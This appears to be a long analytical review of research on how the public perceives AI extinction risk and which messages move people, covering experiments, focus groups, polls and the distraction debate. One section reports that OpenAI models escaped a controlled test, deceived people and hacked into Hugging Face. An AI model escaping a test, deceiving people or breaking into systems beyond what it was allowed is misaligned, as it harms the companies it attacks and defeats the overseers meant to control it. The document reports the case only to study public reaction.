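Whether distance makes people care less is a separate question, and much of the evidence comes from research on climate change. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn et al., 2026) cites reviews that reached conflicting conclusions, partly because researchers measure distance in different ways. For their own experiment, Powdthavee and colleagues published their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance, then randomly assigned American parents to read a factual climate report or an AI-written letter, either from a stranger living in 2050 or from their own future child.

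Both letters increased empathy for future generations, but neither had a detectable effect on support for climate policies or on donations to a reforestation charity, and the child's letter did no better than the stranger's. The main analysis covers only the 1,654 parents who read both of their assigned futures. This left 659 parents in the report group but only 515 and 480 in the letter groups, so the groups may no longer have been comparable.

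The experiment didn't involve AI risk, so applying it to superintelligence is conjecture too. AI is no longer distant for many people. Rutgers found in August 2026 that half of Americans were worried about AI, including 48 percent of daily users. But the step from a chatbot on a phone to a system that nobody can switch off still feels remote.

Trippenbach and colleagues base a related argument on the self-reference effect. In 1977 T. B. Rogers and colleagues found that people remember a word better after deciding whether it describes them. Memory researchers have replicated this many times. But remembering an adjective is very different from believing a forecast, so the effect might be a better explanation for why people forget warnings about AI than for why they doubt them.

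### Exponential growth

In 1975 Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people numbers that grew exponentially and asked them to continue the series by intuition. It was not unusual for two-thirds of participants to answer with less than a tenth of the correct value, and explaining exponential growth beforehand didn't help.

Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every six months, so it reaches 4 after a year. Someone who expects it to keep gaining 3 a year will predict 16 after five years, but it will reach 2^10, or 1,024.

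Researchers have repeatedly found this bias, including in estimates of loan costs, savings and epidemics. Correcting it can change views on policy. In 2020, Joris Lammers and colleagues found that Americans underestimated how fast coronavirus infections were growing, and that those who received a correction supported social distancing more.

Trippenbach and colleagues argue, but don't test, that the same bias makes rapid AI progress feel unrealistic, especially recursive self-improvement, where each improvement would speed up the next. Epidemics are also a simpler case, because everyone agrees that infections will keep multiplying for a while if nothing changes, whereas people dispute whether AI will keep growing this way. One machine learning expert surveyed in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) objected that trends can't predict the future, since extrapolating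 the shrinking of transistors would eventually make them smaller than physics allows. This person evidently understands exponential growth. The objection correctly shows that growth must stop somewhere, but AI could pass human ability long before that.

### Thoughts of death

According to terror management theory, reminders of death lead people to defend their self-esteem and their existing view of the world. In a 1989 experiment, Abram Rosenblatt and colleagues asked 22 municipal judges in Arizona to set bail for a woman accused of prostitution. Judges who had first written about their own death set an average of $455, while the others averaged $50.

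The theory has a poor recent record. A 2010 review of 277 experiments found a substantial average effect. But in 2022 a team led by Richard Klein published an attempt by 21 laboratories to repeat another well-known experiment, in which American students who thought about death became more favorable to a pro-American essay. The laboratories tested more than 2,000 participants and found no effect, even in those that followed the original researchers' advice.

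Trippenbach and colleagues expect most people to dismiss a message as stark as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies", the title of a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. This is also conjecture, and the theory doesn't clearly predict it, because people who already distrust technology companies would be defending their worldview by accepting the message.

### Films

Critics complain that films make a real danger look like entertainment. One expert in Field's survey called it a misconception that AI will become conscious and "try to eliminate humans like many movies". Trippenbach and colleagues accept that *The Matrix* and *Terminator* help audiences picture a loss of control, but worry that killer robots and heroes make the risk seem unfit for serious debate.

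No single original experiment lies behind the idea that an unprecedented danger sounds like fiction. The closest evidence comes from studies of *The Day After Tomorrow*, a 2004 film about abrupt climate change. Thomas Lowe and colleagues surveyed British audiences and found that the film left them more concerned about climate change but less inclined to believe that it would cause extreme events. In the United States, Anthony Leiserowitz also found more concern among people who had seen the film, though they had chosen to see it and may already have been more concerned. The evidence for a loss of belief is thinner than the evidence for increased concern. Any claim that films about AI have either effect is conjecture.

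*The Day After*, a 1983 television film about an extinction threat, nuclear war, raised public concern. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that it could do so because viewers had learned about Hiroshima and Nagasaki at school, and millions remembered bombed cities from the Second World War. On this view, fiction is persuasive when the audience knows of something real that resembles it. Until recently, there was no comparable real event involving AI.

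### Whether explanation is enough

If people find superintelligence implausible because they don't know the arguments, explaining the arguments should change their minds. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to stop the development of superintelligence. On March 11, 2026, he presented the book's case at Harvard, and the physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event and published the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

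They asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, if companies proceeded largely unimpeded. Of about 180 attendees, 89 answered both surveys. Their median answer rose from the 40–60 percent range to the 60–80 percent range, and the mean rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 didn't change it. People who knew little about the subject moved the most:

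| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Only two experts changed their answers, so the last row is weak evidence. Attendees also became somewhat more confident in their estimates, and the share who strongly agreed that reducing extinction risk should be a global priority rose from 73 to 85 percent.

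These results count against the idea that talk of extinction always makes people defensive. They are weak evidence about skeptics, though, because nearly everyone there had chosen to attend a lecture on human extinction. Attendees started with a median estimate of 50 percent, while AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 had a median of 5 percent. Newcomers started with estimates similar to everyone else's, so they weren't skeptics either. There was no control group, and nobody checked whether the change lasted. People who had just listened to Soares may also have felt some pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous poll. Kestin and Soares asked about prior familiarity only after the event, when an hour of new arguments may have changed how much people thought they had known.

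Field's study had a better design and found less of an effect. He surveyed 111 AI experts and randomly assigned each to one of four short readings. Three were warnings, by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, for comparison, was a Wired article about AI misuse that didn't mention existential risk. Before and after reading, participants rated nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly".

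Concern rose slightly, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Only 87 people got past the readings, or about 22 for each text, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. A text that took under five minutes to read was unlikely to have such a large effect on people who think about AI for a living. The experiment therefore leaves open whether explanation can change experts' minds.

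One expert complained that the readings offered "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and others rejected the extrapolation of trends. The experts found Russell's text the most convincing. Field takes this as a sign that experts respond better to respected colleagues than to alarming scenarios, though this difference wasn't statistically significant either.

Field suspects that much skepticism comes from not knowing the research on AI safety. Sixty-three percent of the experts he surveyed had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as self-preservation. Among experts familiar with scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15 percent agreed that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41 percent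 of the other experts. But people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it, and most of the safety researchers in his sample came from a fellowship on the subject. The correlation could also arise because concern leads people to learn about the research.

### What happened when the example was real

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI models had escaped a controlled test and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, without either company knowing at first. OpenAI called it an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Fatimah, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, 2026), and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called it "possibly the first of its kind" (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026).

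By coincidence, the research firm Engagious was testing messages about AI risk that summer. It ran dial tests, in which members of a focus group listen to a script and turn a dial to show how they feel about each part. The groups consisted of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. The first round was on July 28 and 29, and the second on August 13 and 20. Engagious reported the findings in *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026).

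The researchers expected that a script would have to build credibility by starting with people's current concerns before it introduced catastrophic risks. The first-round script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as evidence that these risks were serious. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't, perhaps because they distrust technology executives.

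More details of the Hugging Face incident came out between the rounds, and the researchers replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of it. The script that they ended up recommending has four steps:

1. **Current problems:** jobs, data centers, harm to children, dehumanization and loss of privacy.
2. **Emerging problems:** the Hugging Face incident, including the models' use of deception.
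3. **Future problems:** people causing catastrophes with AI, people using AI to control others, and AI threatening humans by itself.
4. **Government action:** the Department of Energy tests AI systems for risks, companies report incidents and keep a "kill switch", the country tightens export controls on AI chips, states may pass safety laws if Congress doesn't, and citizens get more say over data centers.

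Engagious reported that the new account had a "sizable persuasive effect". Participants no longer saw the future problems as implausible scaremongering. Most hadn't heard of the incident before, and many were horrified.

Participants in the second round also started mentioning science fiction, including *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Maximum Overdrive*, *Mission: Impossible*, *I, Robot*, *Terminator* and particular episodes of *Star Trek*. The script had encouraged this with an admission that the risk sounded like Hollywood. Once participants knew that the incident had really happened, the films apparently helped them make sense of it instead of just making the danger look silly. *The Day After* may have gained in a similar way from its audience's knowledge of Hiroshima.

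Participants supported the six policies from the first round, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives accepted specific measures more readily than "more regulation", because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some liberals doubted that the government would enforce rules competently, and one woman asked who was "regulating the regulators". Some conservative men worried that nothing would hold China back if the United States restrained itself, but most of them favored a binding international agreement. None of the six policies was a ban on superintelligence, so the tests can't show whether the incident makes people want one.

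The researchers also tested an optimistic script, which did badly. Participants didn't believe that AI would deliver the promised benefits for health, longevity, food and the economy, or that it would solve its own energy problem.

The incident's own contribution is uncertain. Focus groups are small and don't represent the population, and the topline contains no scores to show how large the "sizable" effect was. Participants were not randomly assigned to the two scripts, and the second groups met two to three weeks later, after more news about AI.

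The researchers also changed several things at once. They removed the executives, added the incident, acknowledged science fiction, and replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the more effective claim that it is dehumanizing. Conservatives might have responded better to any script that didn't quote Sam Altman. An experiment could separate the effects of the executives and the incident by randomly giving people one of four scripts: with only the executives, only the incident, both, or neither.

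OpenAI disclosed the incident a week before the first round, so it was already public when conservatives found the future risks implausible. If the incident caused the different response in August, it did so because someone told participants about it in a way they could follow.

Their reaction also went further than the incident strictly justifies. The incident shows that AI systems can break out of a test and attack another company, but it is much weaker evidence about extinction, since these models weren't superintelligent and people stopped them. Suppose someone puts the chance of an eventual AI catastrophe at 1 percent, and thinks an incident like this is three times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the incident should raise their estimate to about 3 percent, which is a big relative change but still leaves a catastrophe very unlikely in their view.

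### Focusing events

In the 1990s, the political scientist Thomas Birkland developed a theory of how events like this affect policy. He defines a focusing event as one that is sudden and relatively rare, does harm or suggests that greater harm is possible, affects a particular place or community, and becomes known to officials and the public at almost the same time. Because nobody can plan for such an event, established interests briefly lose control of what politicians talk about, and groups that already have a proposal can present it as the solution.

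The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill is a standard example of an accident that led to legislation. Congress had argued for more than a decade about who should pay for spills. It passed the Oil Pollution Act 17 months after the tanker ran aground off Alaska in March 1989.

A shocking event doesn't guarantee a new law, however, because organized opponents can wait until attention fades. After a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in December 2012, about nine in ten Americans supported background checks for all gun buyers. A narrower bill still failed in the Senate four months later.

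The Hugging Face incident fits only part of Birkland's definition. It was sudden and rare, and it suggested that worse could follow. But the victim was a technology company that most people don't know, there was nothing to film, and the details emerged over weeks. If the Engagious participants were typical, most of the public hadn't noticed it by August. Politicians and campaigners had noticed, and Sanders and Casar cited this kind of incident when they announced their bill about six weeks after the disclosure. It may therefore have worked as a focusing event in Congress before it did among voters.

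People also have to agree on what an event means. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that responses to AI will depend on how people interpret it as well as on what it does. His paper is theoretical, but the reactions in July illustrate the point, because someone who accepted every fact about the incident could still have agreed with any of three conclusions. OpenAI argued that models with advanced hacking skills could help defenders find weaknesses first. Delangue concluded that AI safety needs openness and "broad access to AI for every defender". Sanders saw such incidents as a reason to stop building more powerful systems.

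### Polls before and after the incident

Polls from the autumn mostly look like those from the spring, which suggests that the incident didn't change the public's mind as it seemed to change the minds of the August focus groups. For example, answers to Quinnipiac's question about harm and good in daily life hardly changed between March and September.

*Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (Reuters, 2026) reports that 39 percent of adults in a September Reuters/Ipsos poll said AI was having a negative impact on society, a new high and up from 36 percent in August. The September poll had a margin of error of 3 points. If August's was similar, the margin for the difference is about 4 points (3 × √2), so the rise could be chance. Both polls were also taken after the disclosure, so they can't measure its immediate effect.

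YouGov has asked since 2023 how concerned people are that AI will cause the end of the human race. In the first poll, 19 percent were very concerned and 27 percent somewhat concerned, or 46 percent in all. By late 2024 the total had fallen to 36 percent, according to MarketingProfs. Concern fell those 10 points without any obvious reassuring event, so it can presumably also rise without an alarming one.

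In YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of concerned liberals rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in 2026, while the share of concerned conservatives barely changed, from 45 to 44 percent. These readings are three years apart, so the incident can't explain much of the liberal increase. Conservatives in the focus groups changed their reaction when they heard about a real case, but conservatives in general were no more worried than in 2023, most likely because few of them had heard a clear account of it.

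In Jain's early June poll, 27 percent of voters thought extinction from AI was likely. In September, about two-thirds of respondents to a poll reported in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) saw a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. "Likely" is a much higher bar than "moderate risk", so the difference doesn't mean that belief more than doubled over the summer.

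September's polls also measured reactions to more than the Hugging Face incident. A researcher had just left Anthropic over fears of an existential threat, and the Anthropic scientist Evan Hubinger had put the chance of such a catastrophe within a decade above 10 percent. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69 percent said they had followed news about AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight. To isolate the incident's effect, a pollster would have had to ask the same question shortly before and after July 21, and ask respondents whether they had heard of the incident.

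The biggest change in recent years had a different cause, OpenAI's release of ChatGPT. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. The share who were more concerned rose from 38 percent in 2022 to 52 percent in 2023, after the release, and was still 52 percent in June 2026. The release wasn't a disaster, and most users liked the product, but millions of people could suddenly see for themselves what AI could do. Few of them will ever be able to observe a security breach so directly.

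### Evidence that few people can see

By November 2026, researchers could also measure part of the process that is supposed to lead to superintelligence. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, gained access to Anthropic's internal data. Its November 5 report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI helping with the research.

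This bears on the objection that recursive self-improvement is only an extrapolation from a graph. AI was already speeding up the development of better AI, although people still ran the process and the estimate covers only tasks with clear specifications. Doubling a growth rate also more than doubles the growth over a year. A quantity that doubles every six months grows fourfold in a year, but one that doubles every three months grows sixteenfold.

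METR's estimate has almost none of the features that make the Hugging Face incident persuasive to the public. It has no victim or plot, and understanding it requires the kind of reasoning that Wagenaar and Sagaria's participants struggled with. Outsiders also can't fully check it, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers speed up.

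## What experiments find about extinction and near-term framings

Warnings about extinction make people somewhat more worried about extinction, but they seem to be among the least effective ways to get people to act. Academics measured the effect on worry in large randomized experiments, while the evidence on action is thinner and comes mostly from groups that want to help AI safety campaigns. Engagious, which played whole scripts to focus groups, also favored starting with current problems and raising catastrophe later.

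Some of this research also tests the distraction thesis, which holds that warnings about extinction draw attention away from near-term harms. The thesis looks weak for individuals, but it is still mostly untested for legislatures, newsrooms and research funders.

### Headlines about extinction

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reported three online experiments with 10,800 participants, none of whom took part twice. The first had 3,000 Americans in February 2024, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and the third had 4,800 Americans in June. Hoes and Gilardi, both political scientists, published their hypotheses in advance and recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

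They randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a catastrophic threat. A second group read five about its immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and the fourth read nothing. The headlines came from real news stories, but ChatGPT rewrote them all in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic and not in tone or political slant.

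Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the last experiment, they rated whether AI was capable of causing each outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be. The table gives the effect of the extinction headlines.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Clear after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
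| AI's capability to cause existential risks | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | No |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of immediate harms | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | Narrowly not |
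| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

The last column matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses. At the usual 5 percent threshold, about three of them would look true by chance even if the headlines had no effect, so they applied a stricter standard.

The extinction headlines made people more inclined to think AI could cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. That effect is modest but reasonable for five headlines, and it appeared weaker when the same people answered on a ten-point scale. Participants in the June experiment still thought existential risks were less likely than immediate ones, and that AI was less capable of causing them.

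If extinction headlines distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. Seven of the table's ten rows concern immediate harms, and six of those effects are positive. The exception comes from the May experiment, in which people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower. That effect just missed the stricter standard, so it was worth testing again. Hoes and Gilardi did so in June with a larger sample, and people who had read about extinction rated the impact 0.11 points higher, a difference well within chance.

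A result that could be due to chance doesn't prove that the effect is zero. The published P value of 0.45 implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points for the June estimate, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of 0.2 to a rise of 0.4. A fall as large as May's is therefore unlikely, but a small one is still possible.

The impact question is also imprecise. Participants rated the impact of existential risks about the same as that of immediate harms. That can't be right if they took the question literally, since human extinction would be worse than biased hiring software. Perhaps they gave high scores to everything. The voters surveyed by Gruetzemacher and colleagues rated existential risks as much more damaging than other kinds, so people can make the distinction when a survey elicits it.

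A bigger limitation is that ratings don't force participants to choose, so they can give both extinction and misinformation a 9. Critics who complain of distraction are mostly worried about what people neglect when they can't attend to everything. Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants for rankings, but based their published test of distraction on the ratings. They also measured responses right after a single reading, so their results can't show the effect of years of headlines.

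Hoes put the finding more carefully than the paper's title does, saying in the University of Zurich's announcement that talking about long-term dangers doesn't necessarily make people less alert to current ones. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary sympathetic to concern about existential risk, goes further and concludes from the experiments that the distraction claim "simply is not true". It usefully notes that Hoes had announced the results on social media with a reference to "sci-fi doom", so she was evidently not trying to defend people who warn about extinction.

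### Choosing the best and worst message

The Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that tries to raise public awareness of AI's risks, surveyed 1,063 Americans on October 20 and 21, 2025. It had them choose among 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Trippenbach and colleagues, who published the results, wanted to know which messages would make people most likely to take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative.

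The researchers used best-worst scaling, also called maximum difference scaling or MaxDiff. Jordan Louviere, a marketing researcher, devised the method in the late 1980s, and an early application measured public concern about food safety. Each question shows a few items, and the respondent picks the most and least compelling. The simplest way to score an item is to subtract the number of times people picked it as least compelling from the number of times they picked it as most compelling, then divide by the number of times they saw it.

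Suppose 100 people each see the same four messages once:

| Message | Chosen best | Chosen worst | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 40 | 10 | (40 − 10) / 100 = 0.30 |
| Children | 35 | 15 | (35 − 15) / 100 = 0.20 |
| Weapons | 15 | 30 | (15 − 30) / 100 = −0.15 |
| Extinction | 10 | 45 | (10 − 45) / 100 = −0.35 |

Scores run from −1, if everyone picks the message as worst, to 1, if everyone picks it as best. This method has advantages over asking people to rate each message, because many people rate everything highly and some are more generous than others.

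But the scores in the example add up to zero, and they always will when people see every message equally often, because each question produces one best and one worst. Some message therefore has to come out negative. The table would look the same whether all 100 people would sign a petition after reading any of the four messages or none of them would sign anything.

A message's score also depends on the other messages tested. If the researchers replaced the jobs and children messages with two dull ones, the extinction message might move to the top without anyone changing their mind about it. A message that 45 people love and 45 people hate scores zero, the same as a message that nobody picks. A campaign looking for a few hundred committed volunteers might well prefer the divisive message.

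Best-worst scaling measures the relative appeal of messages. It can't show whether a message changed anyone's opinion, because respondents aren't asked about AI both before and after reading it, and there is no comparison group that reads nothing. In the Seismic test, every respondent also saw a mix of themes, so even a later question about policy couldn't have isolated the effect of any one theme.

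In the actual test, each person answered 15 questions, each showing four randomly chosen messages from a set of 18. Each person therefore saw a given message about three times, and each message appeared about 3,500 times across the sample. Messages about jobs had the highest average score. The three messages about children also scored very well, and their scores varied the least. Messages about weapons scored in the middle. People were more likely to reject messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk, with existential risk scoring lowest.

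Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most demographic groups. It did slightly better among people aged 18 to 24, who put it fourth of six. In the study, the theme mattered more than the tactic, such as telling a story or saying that many other people agree.

Three messages are still a small sample of everything one could say about extinction. In the mental health theme, for example, a single message pulled the average down from about zero. It described AI as a good therapist "until it made me doubt what's even real anymore". An unlucky choice of wording could have hurt the existential risk theme in the same way, though it's less likely to explain why that theme came last.

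The middling result for weapons of mass destruction suggests that the scale of a threat isn't what puts people off. Messages about these weapons also concern catastrophes, but they scored higher than those about inequality and mental health, and they appealed most to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. People already know what a weapon does, whereas an AI takeover lacks a familiar mechanism. This fits the psychological explanations in the previous section, but the test can't separate it from other differences between the messages. Trippenbach and colleagues also suspect that world events at the time had raised the scores for weapons.

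The messages people find compelling in a survey may also differ from the ones that move them to act. LSE's *How climate movements can use social media* (2026) describes a field experiment in which researchers working with Extinction Rebellion UK randomly showed different Facebook ads to over 350,000 users in three British cities. People said they preferred polite invitations, but urgent, directive messages worked better. Trippenbach and colleagues found something similar in their focus groups. Participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected their own employment with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The highest-scoring theme may therefore produce fewer petitions than its score suggests.

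Two of the four researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, one for the campaign agency Blue State and one for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They say that the public needs mobilizing and that warnings about mortal danger moved them to act. They take the danger seriously, so skepticism gave them no reason to want the extinction message to fail. But their paper argues for building a movement on near-term harms, which gave them a reason to want results that supported that strategy.

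### The British trial

Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, ran a trial in March 2026 that came closer to measuring the effects of messages. It randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI and then measured their willingness to act. Environmental harms scored 100 on the trial's index, jobs 58, relationships 38 and human extinction 14. This account comes from *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the forum LessWrong by a technology founder who argues for near-term messages.

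The index evidently gives the best-performing message 100, so extinction's score of 14 doesn't mean that 14 percent of people would act, or show how large the differences between messages are. Suppose the scores reflect how much each message raised willingness on a ten-point scale, from a starting level of 4. If the environmental message raised it to 6, the extinction message raised it to 4.28. If the environmental message raised it only to 4.5, the extinction message raised it to 4.07. The scores are 100 and 14 in both cases, but the choice of message would matter much more to a campaigner in the first.

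Over a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end of the study. Signing is better evidence of support than a statement of intent, but the overall figure doesn't show which messages led people to sign, or how many would have signed without reading any.

Anger was the only emotion that predicted action, but the trial randomly assigned messages, not emotions, so it doesn't show that anger caused people to act. People who already distrusted AI companies may have been both angrier and more willing to sign. The news could also have influenced the results. Anger about child safety surged in participants' written answers during the peak week of a scandal over people using the chatbot Grok to make fake nude images.

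The post treats events outside the trial as confirmation. PauseAI, a group that campaigns on extinction risk, drew about 300 people to its largest protest, in London in February 2026, while a petition against one data center in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures. But signing a petition takes far less time than attending a protest. The residents were also defending their own town and had a realistic chance of winning, which they did.

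The post isn't reliable on every point. It says the Seismic Foundation found that concern about losing control of AI had fallen from 67 to 36 percent in two years, but Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work at the foundation, describe this concern as steady at around 60 percent. This discrepancy is a reason to treat the trial's numbers with some caution too, though its ranking and Seismic's put the same item last.

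Jobs ranked first in the American test but well behind the environment in the British trial. Seismic's American test didn't include an environmental theme, which might have outranked jobs there too. Britons and Americans may also differ, and finding a message compelling isn't the same as being willing to act on it.

Social Change Lab isn't neutral either. In its Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, it promised evidence that AI safety campaigners could "use immediately". It planned for about 1,600 participants in eight groups, but the British trial was more than twice that size. If the trial kept eight groups, each had about 430 people. A group that advises campaigners has an interest in finding that some message works, but no obvious interest in finding that a message other than extinction works best.

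### Messages and support for policy

Fewer experiments measure support for specific policies. In November 2025, the economist Brodeur tested messages about AI's effect on the environment in a preregistered experiment with 2,142 Americans. Negative messages increased support for regulating AI and reduced support for government subsidies. It made little difference whether a scientist or a journalist delivered the message. So a near-term framing can change views on policy, not only on AI itself. The experiment didn't include an extinction message, so it can't show whether one would change those views more.

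Explaining superintelligence may also increase support for regulation, though the evidence is weak. In a pilot study by Wilson, an advocate of public outreach on AI risk, people read a three-minute article on the subject. Afterward, 52 percent were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 56 percent moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation. A pilot like this can easily overstate a message's effect, since participants can guess what the researcher hopes to hear.

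In *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), the FrameWorks Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to communicate about social issues, recommends telling people how AI depends on data and human decisions at every step, and giving real examples of harm to communities, especially marginalized ones. The institute says this helps people see how AI reproduces existing biases and why regulating it is a matter of social justice. These recommendations are about fairness and don't rank extinction against other concerns.

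Campaigners against superintelligence would still find part of the institute's advice awkward. The institute wants communicators to distinguish AI from human intelligence and stress that people design and run it, because people who understand this see that they can influence AI. Campaigners who warn of loss of control have to say that this influence could end. The two messages are compatible, since people could use their influence now to avoid losing it, but an audience may not get both from a short advertisement.

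### Concern, policy support and action

The experiments used different measures of whether a framing works, so their results don't contradict each other. Hoes and Gilardi measured what people believe about risks, Brodeur measured support for policies, and Social Change Lab measured willingness to act. Trippenbach and colleagues also asked about action, but they measured which messages people preferred.

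Belief in a risk, support for regulation, and willingness to act can easily change independently. Someone who reads that AI could end humanity may believe it a little more, favor regulation as much as before, and do nothing because they can't see what difference they would make. The same person might go to a town meeting about a data center that will raise their electricity bill. Jain's poll showed a similar gap between expecting extinction and treating AI as a priority, and Powdthavee and colleagues found a gap between empathy for future generations and support for climate policy.

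Low scores for extinction messages are therefore poor evidence that the public finds the danger absurd. A message can rank last because people have heard it before, because it depresses them, or because another message concerns their children. Campaigners also can't cite Hoes and Gilardi as evidence that extinction headlines will build a movement, because a quarter-point rise in perceived capability doesn't show that people will sign a petition or vote on the issue.

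The right message also depends on the audience. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, ControlAI, the nonprofit behind the British poll on smarter-than-human AI, persuaded more than 100 parliamentarians from different parties to publicly back AI safety measures by warning of catastrophe. A legislator can hear the argument in a long meeting and has the power to act on it. The surveys tested short messages on members of the public, who had less time with the argument and lack that power. Some campaigns try to combine near-term and long-term concerns, but whether support for one kind of policy carries over to the other is a separate question.

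### The distraction thesis

The distraction thesis gained prominence in 2023, soon after the open letters. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how experts assess risk in public, discusses its best-known statement, a *Nature* editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editors called the doomsday stories fearmongering. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru, a prominent critic of the focus on extinction, called them a diversion by people who also invest heavily in AI companies.

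The claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms has an individual version and an institutional one. In the individual version, a person who hears about extinction becomes less concerned about harms such as biased software. In the institutional version, talk of extinction takes up hearings, news coverage, research grants and regulators' time, and helps companies decide what everyone else discusses, even if nobody's concerns change.

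Politicians have made the institutional argument themselves. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a committee of the British House of Lords thought fears of an existential threat were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, such as cyberattacks and disinformation. The committee considered catastrophic risks less likely but said they couldn't be ruled out.

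Hoes and Gilardi tested the individual version of the distraction claim and found no consistent support for it. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, accept the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but point out that the experiments don't show what happens to agenda-setting, funding and regulatory attention. Surveys of individuals can't settle that question, because every member of a committee might care as much as ever about biased software while the committee still finds no time for it.

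Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the institutional version as a formal argument. They pieced it together from several critics, none of whom necessarily accepts all of it:

1. Discussion of existential risk has four effects. It increases hype and investment in AI. It lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for regulating themselves. It lets AI companies center public discussion on future risks. And it leads politicians to focus their legislation on possible future AI.
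2. If it has these effects, it distracts from addressing the real harms that AI causes today.
3. Therefore, it distracts from addressing those harms.

The argument is valid, so an opponent has to reject one of its two premises. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold from its 2022 level to $25.2 billion. But they see no evidence that warnings about extinction caused the increase, and they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation because it could have increased both investment and worry. Even if the warnings had brought in money, some of it could have gone toward fixing current problems.

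They make a similar case about executives, who were prominent among the signatories of the Statement on AI Risk but signed alongside academics, politicians and members of civil society who had no company to protect. Not all companies have found talk of extinction useful. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, used the distraction argument himself, dismissing speculation about future AI and saying that current problems deserved full attention.

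The philosophers' criticism weakens the claims about investment and executives, but a lack of evidence that warnings had an effect doesn't show that they had none. One of the philosophers, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organized the pause letters, so readers may want to check their reasoning especially carefully. Their argument about investment is fairly sound, because the critics' causal claim there is speculative.

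The claim that warnings about extinction distract legislators from present harms is harder to dismiss, but it depends on whether the total attention legislators give AI is fixed. If a committee holds ten hearings a year on AI and gives three of them to extinction, seven are left for everything else. But if alarm about extinction persuades the committee to hold 15 hearings, and three are still about extinction, 12 are left for problems like biased software, two more than if it had spent all ten on present harms.

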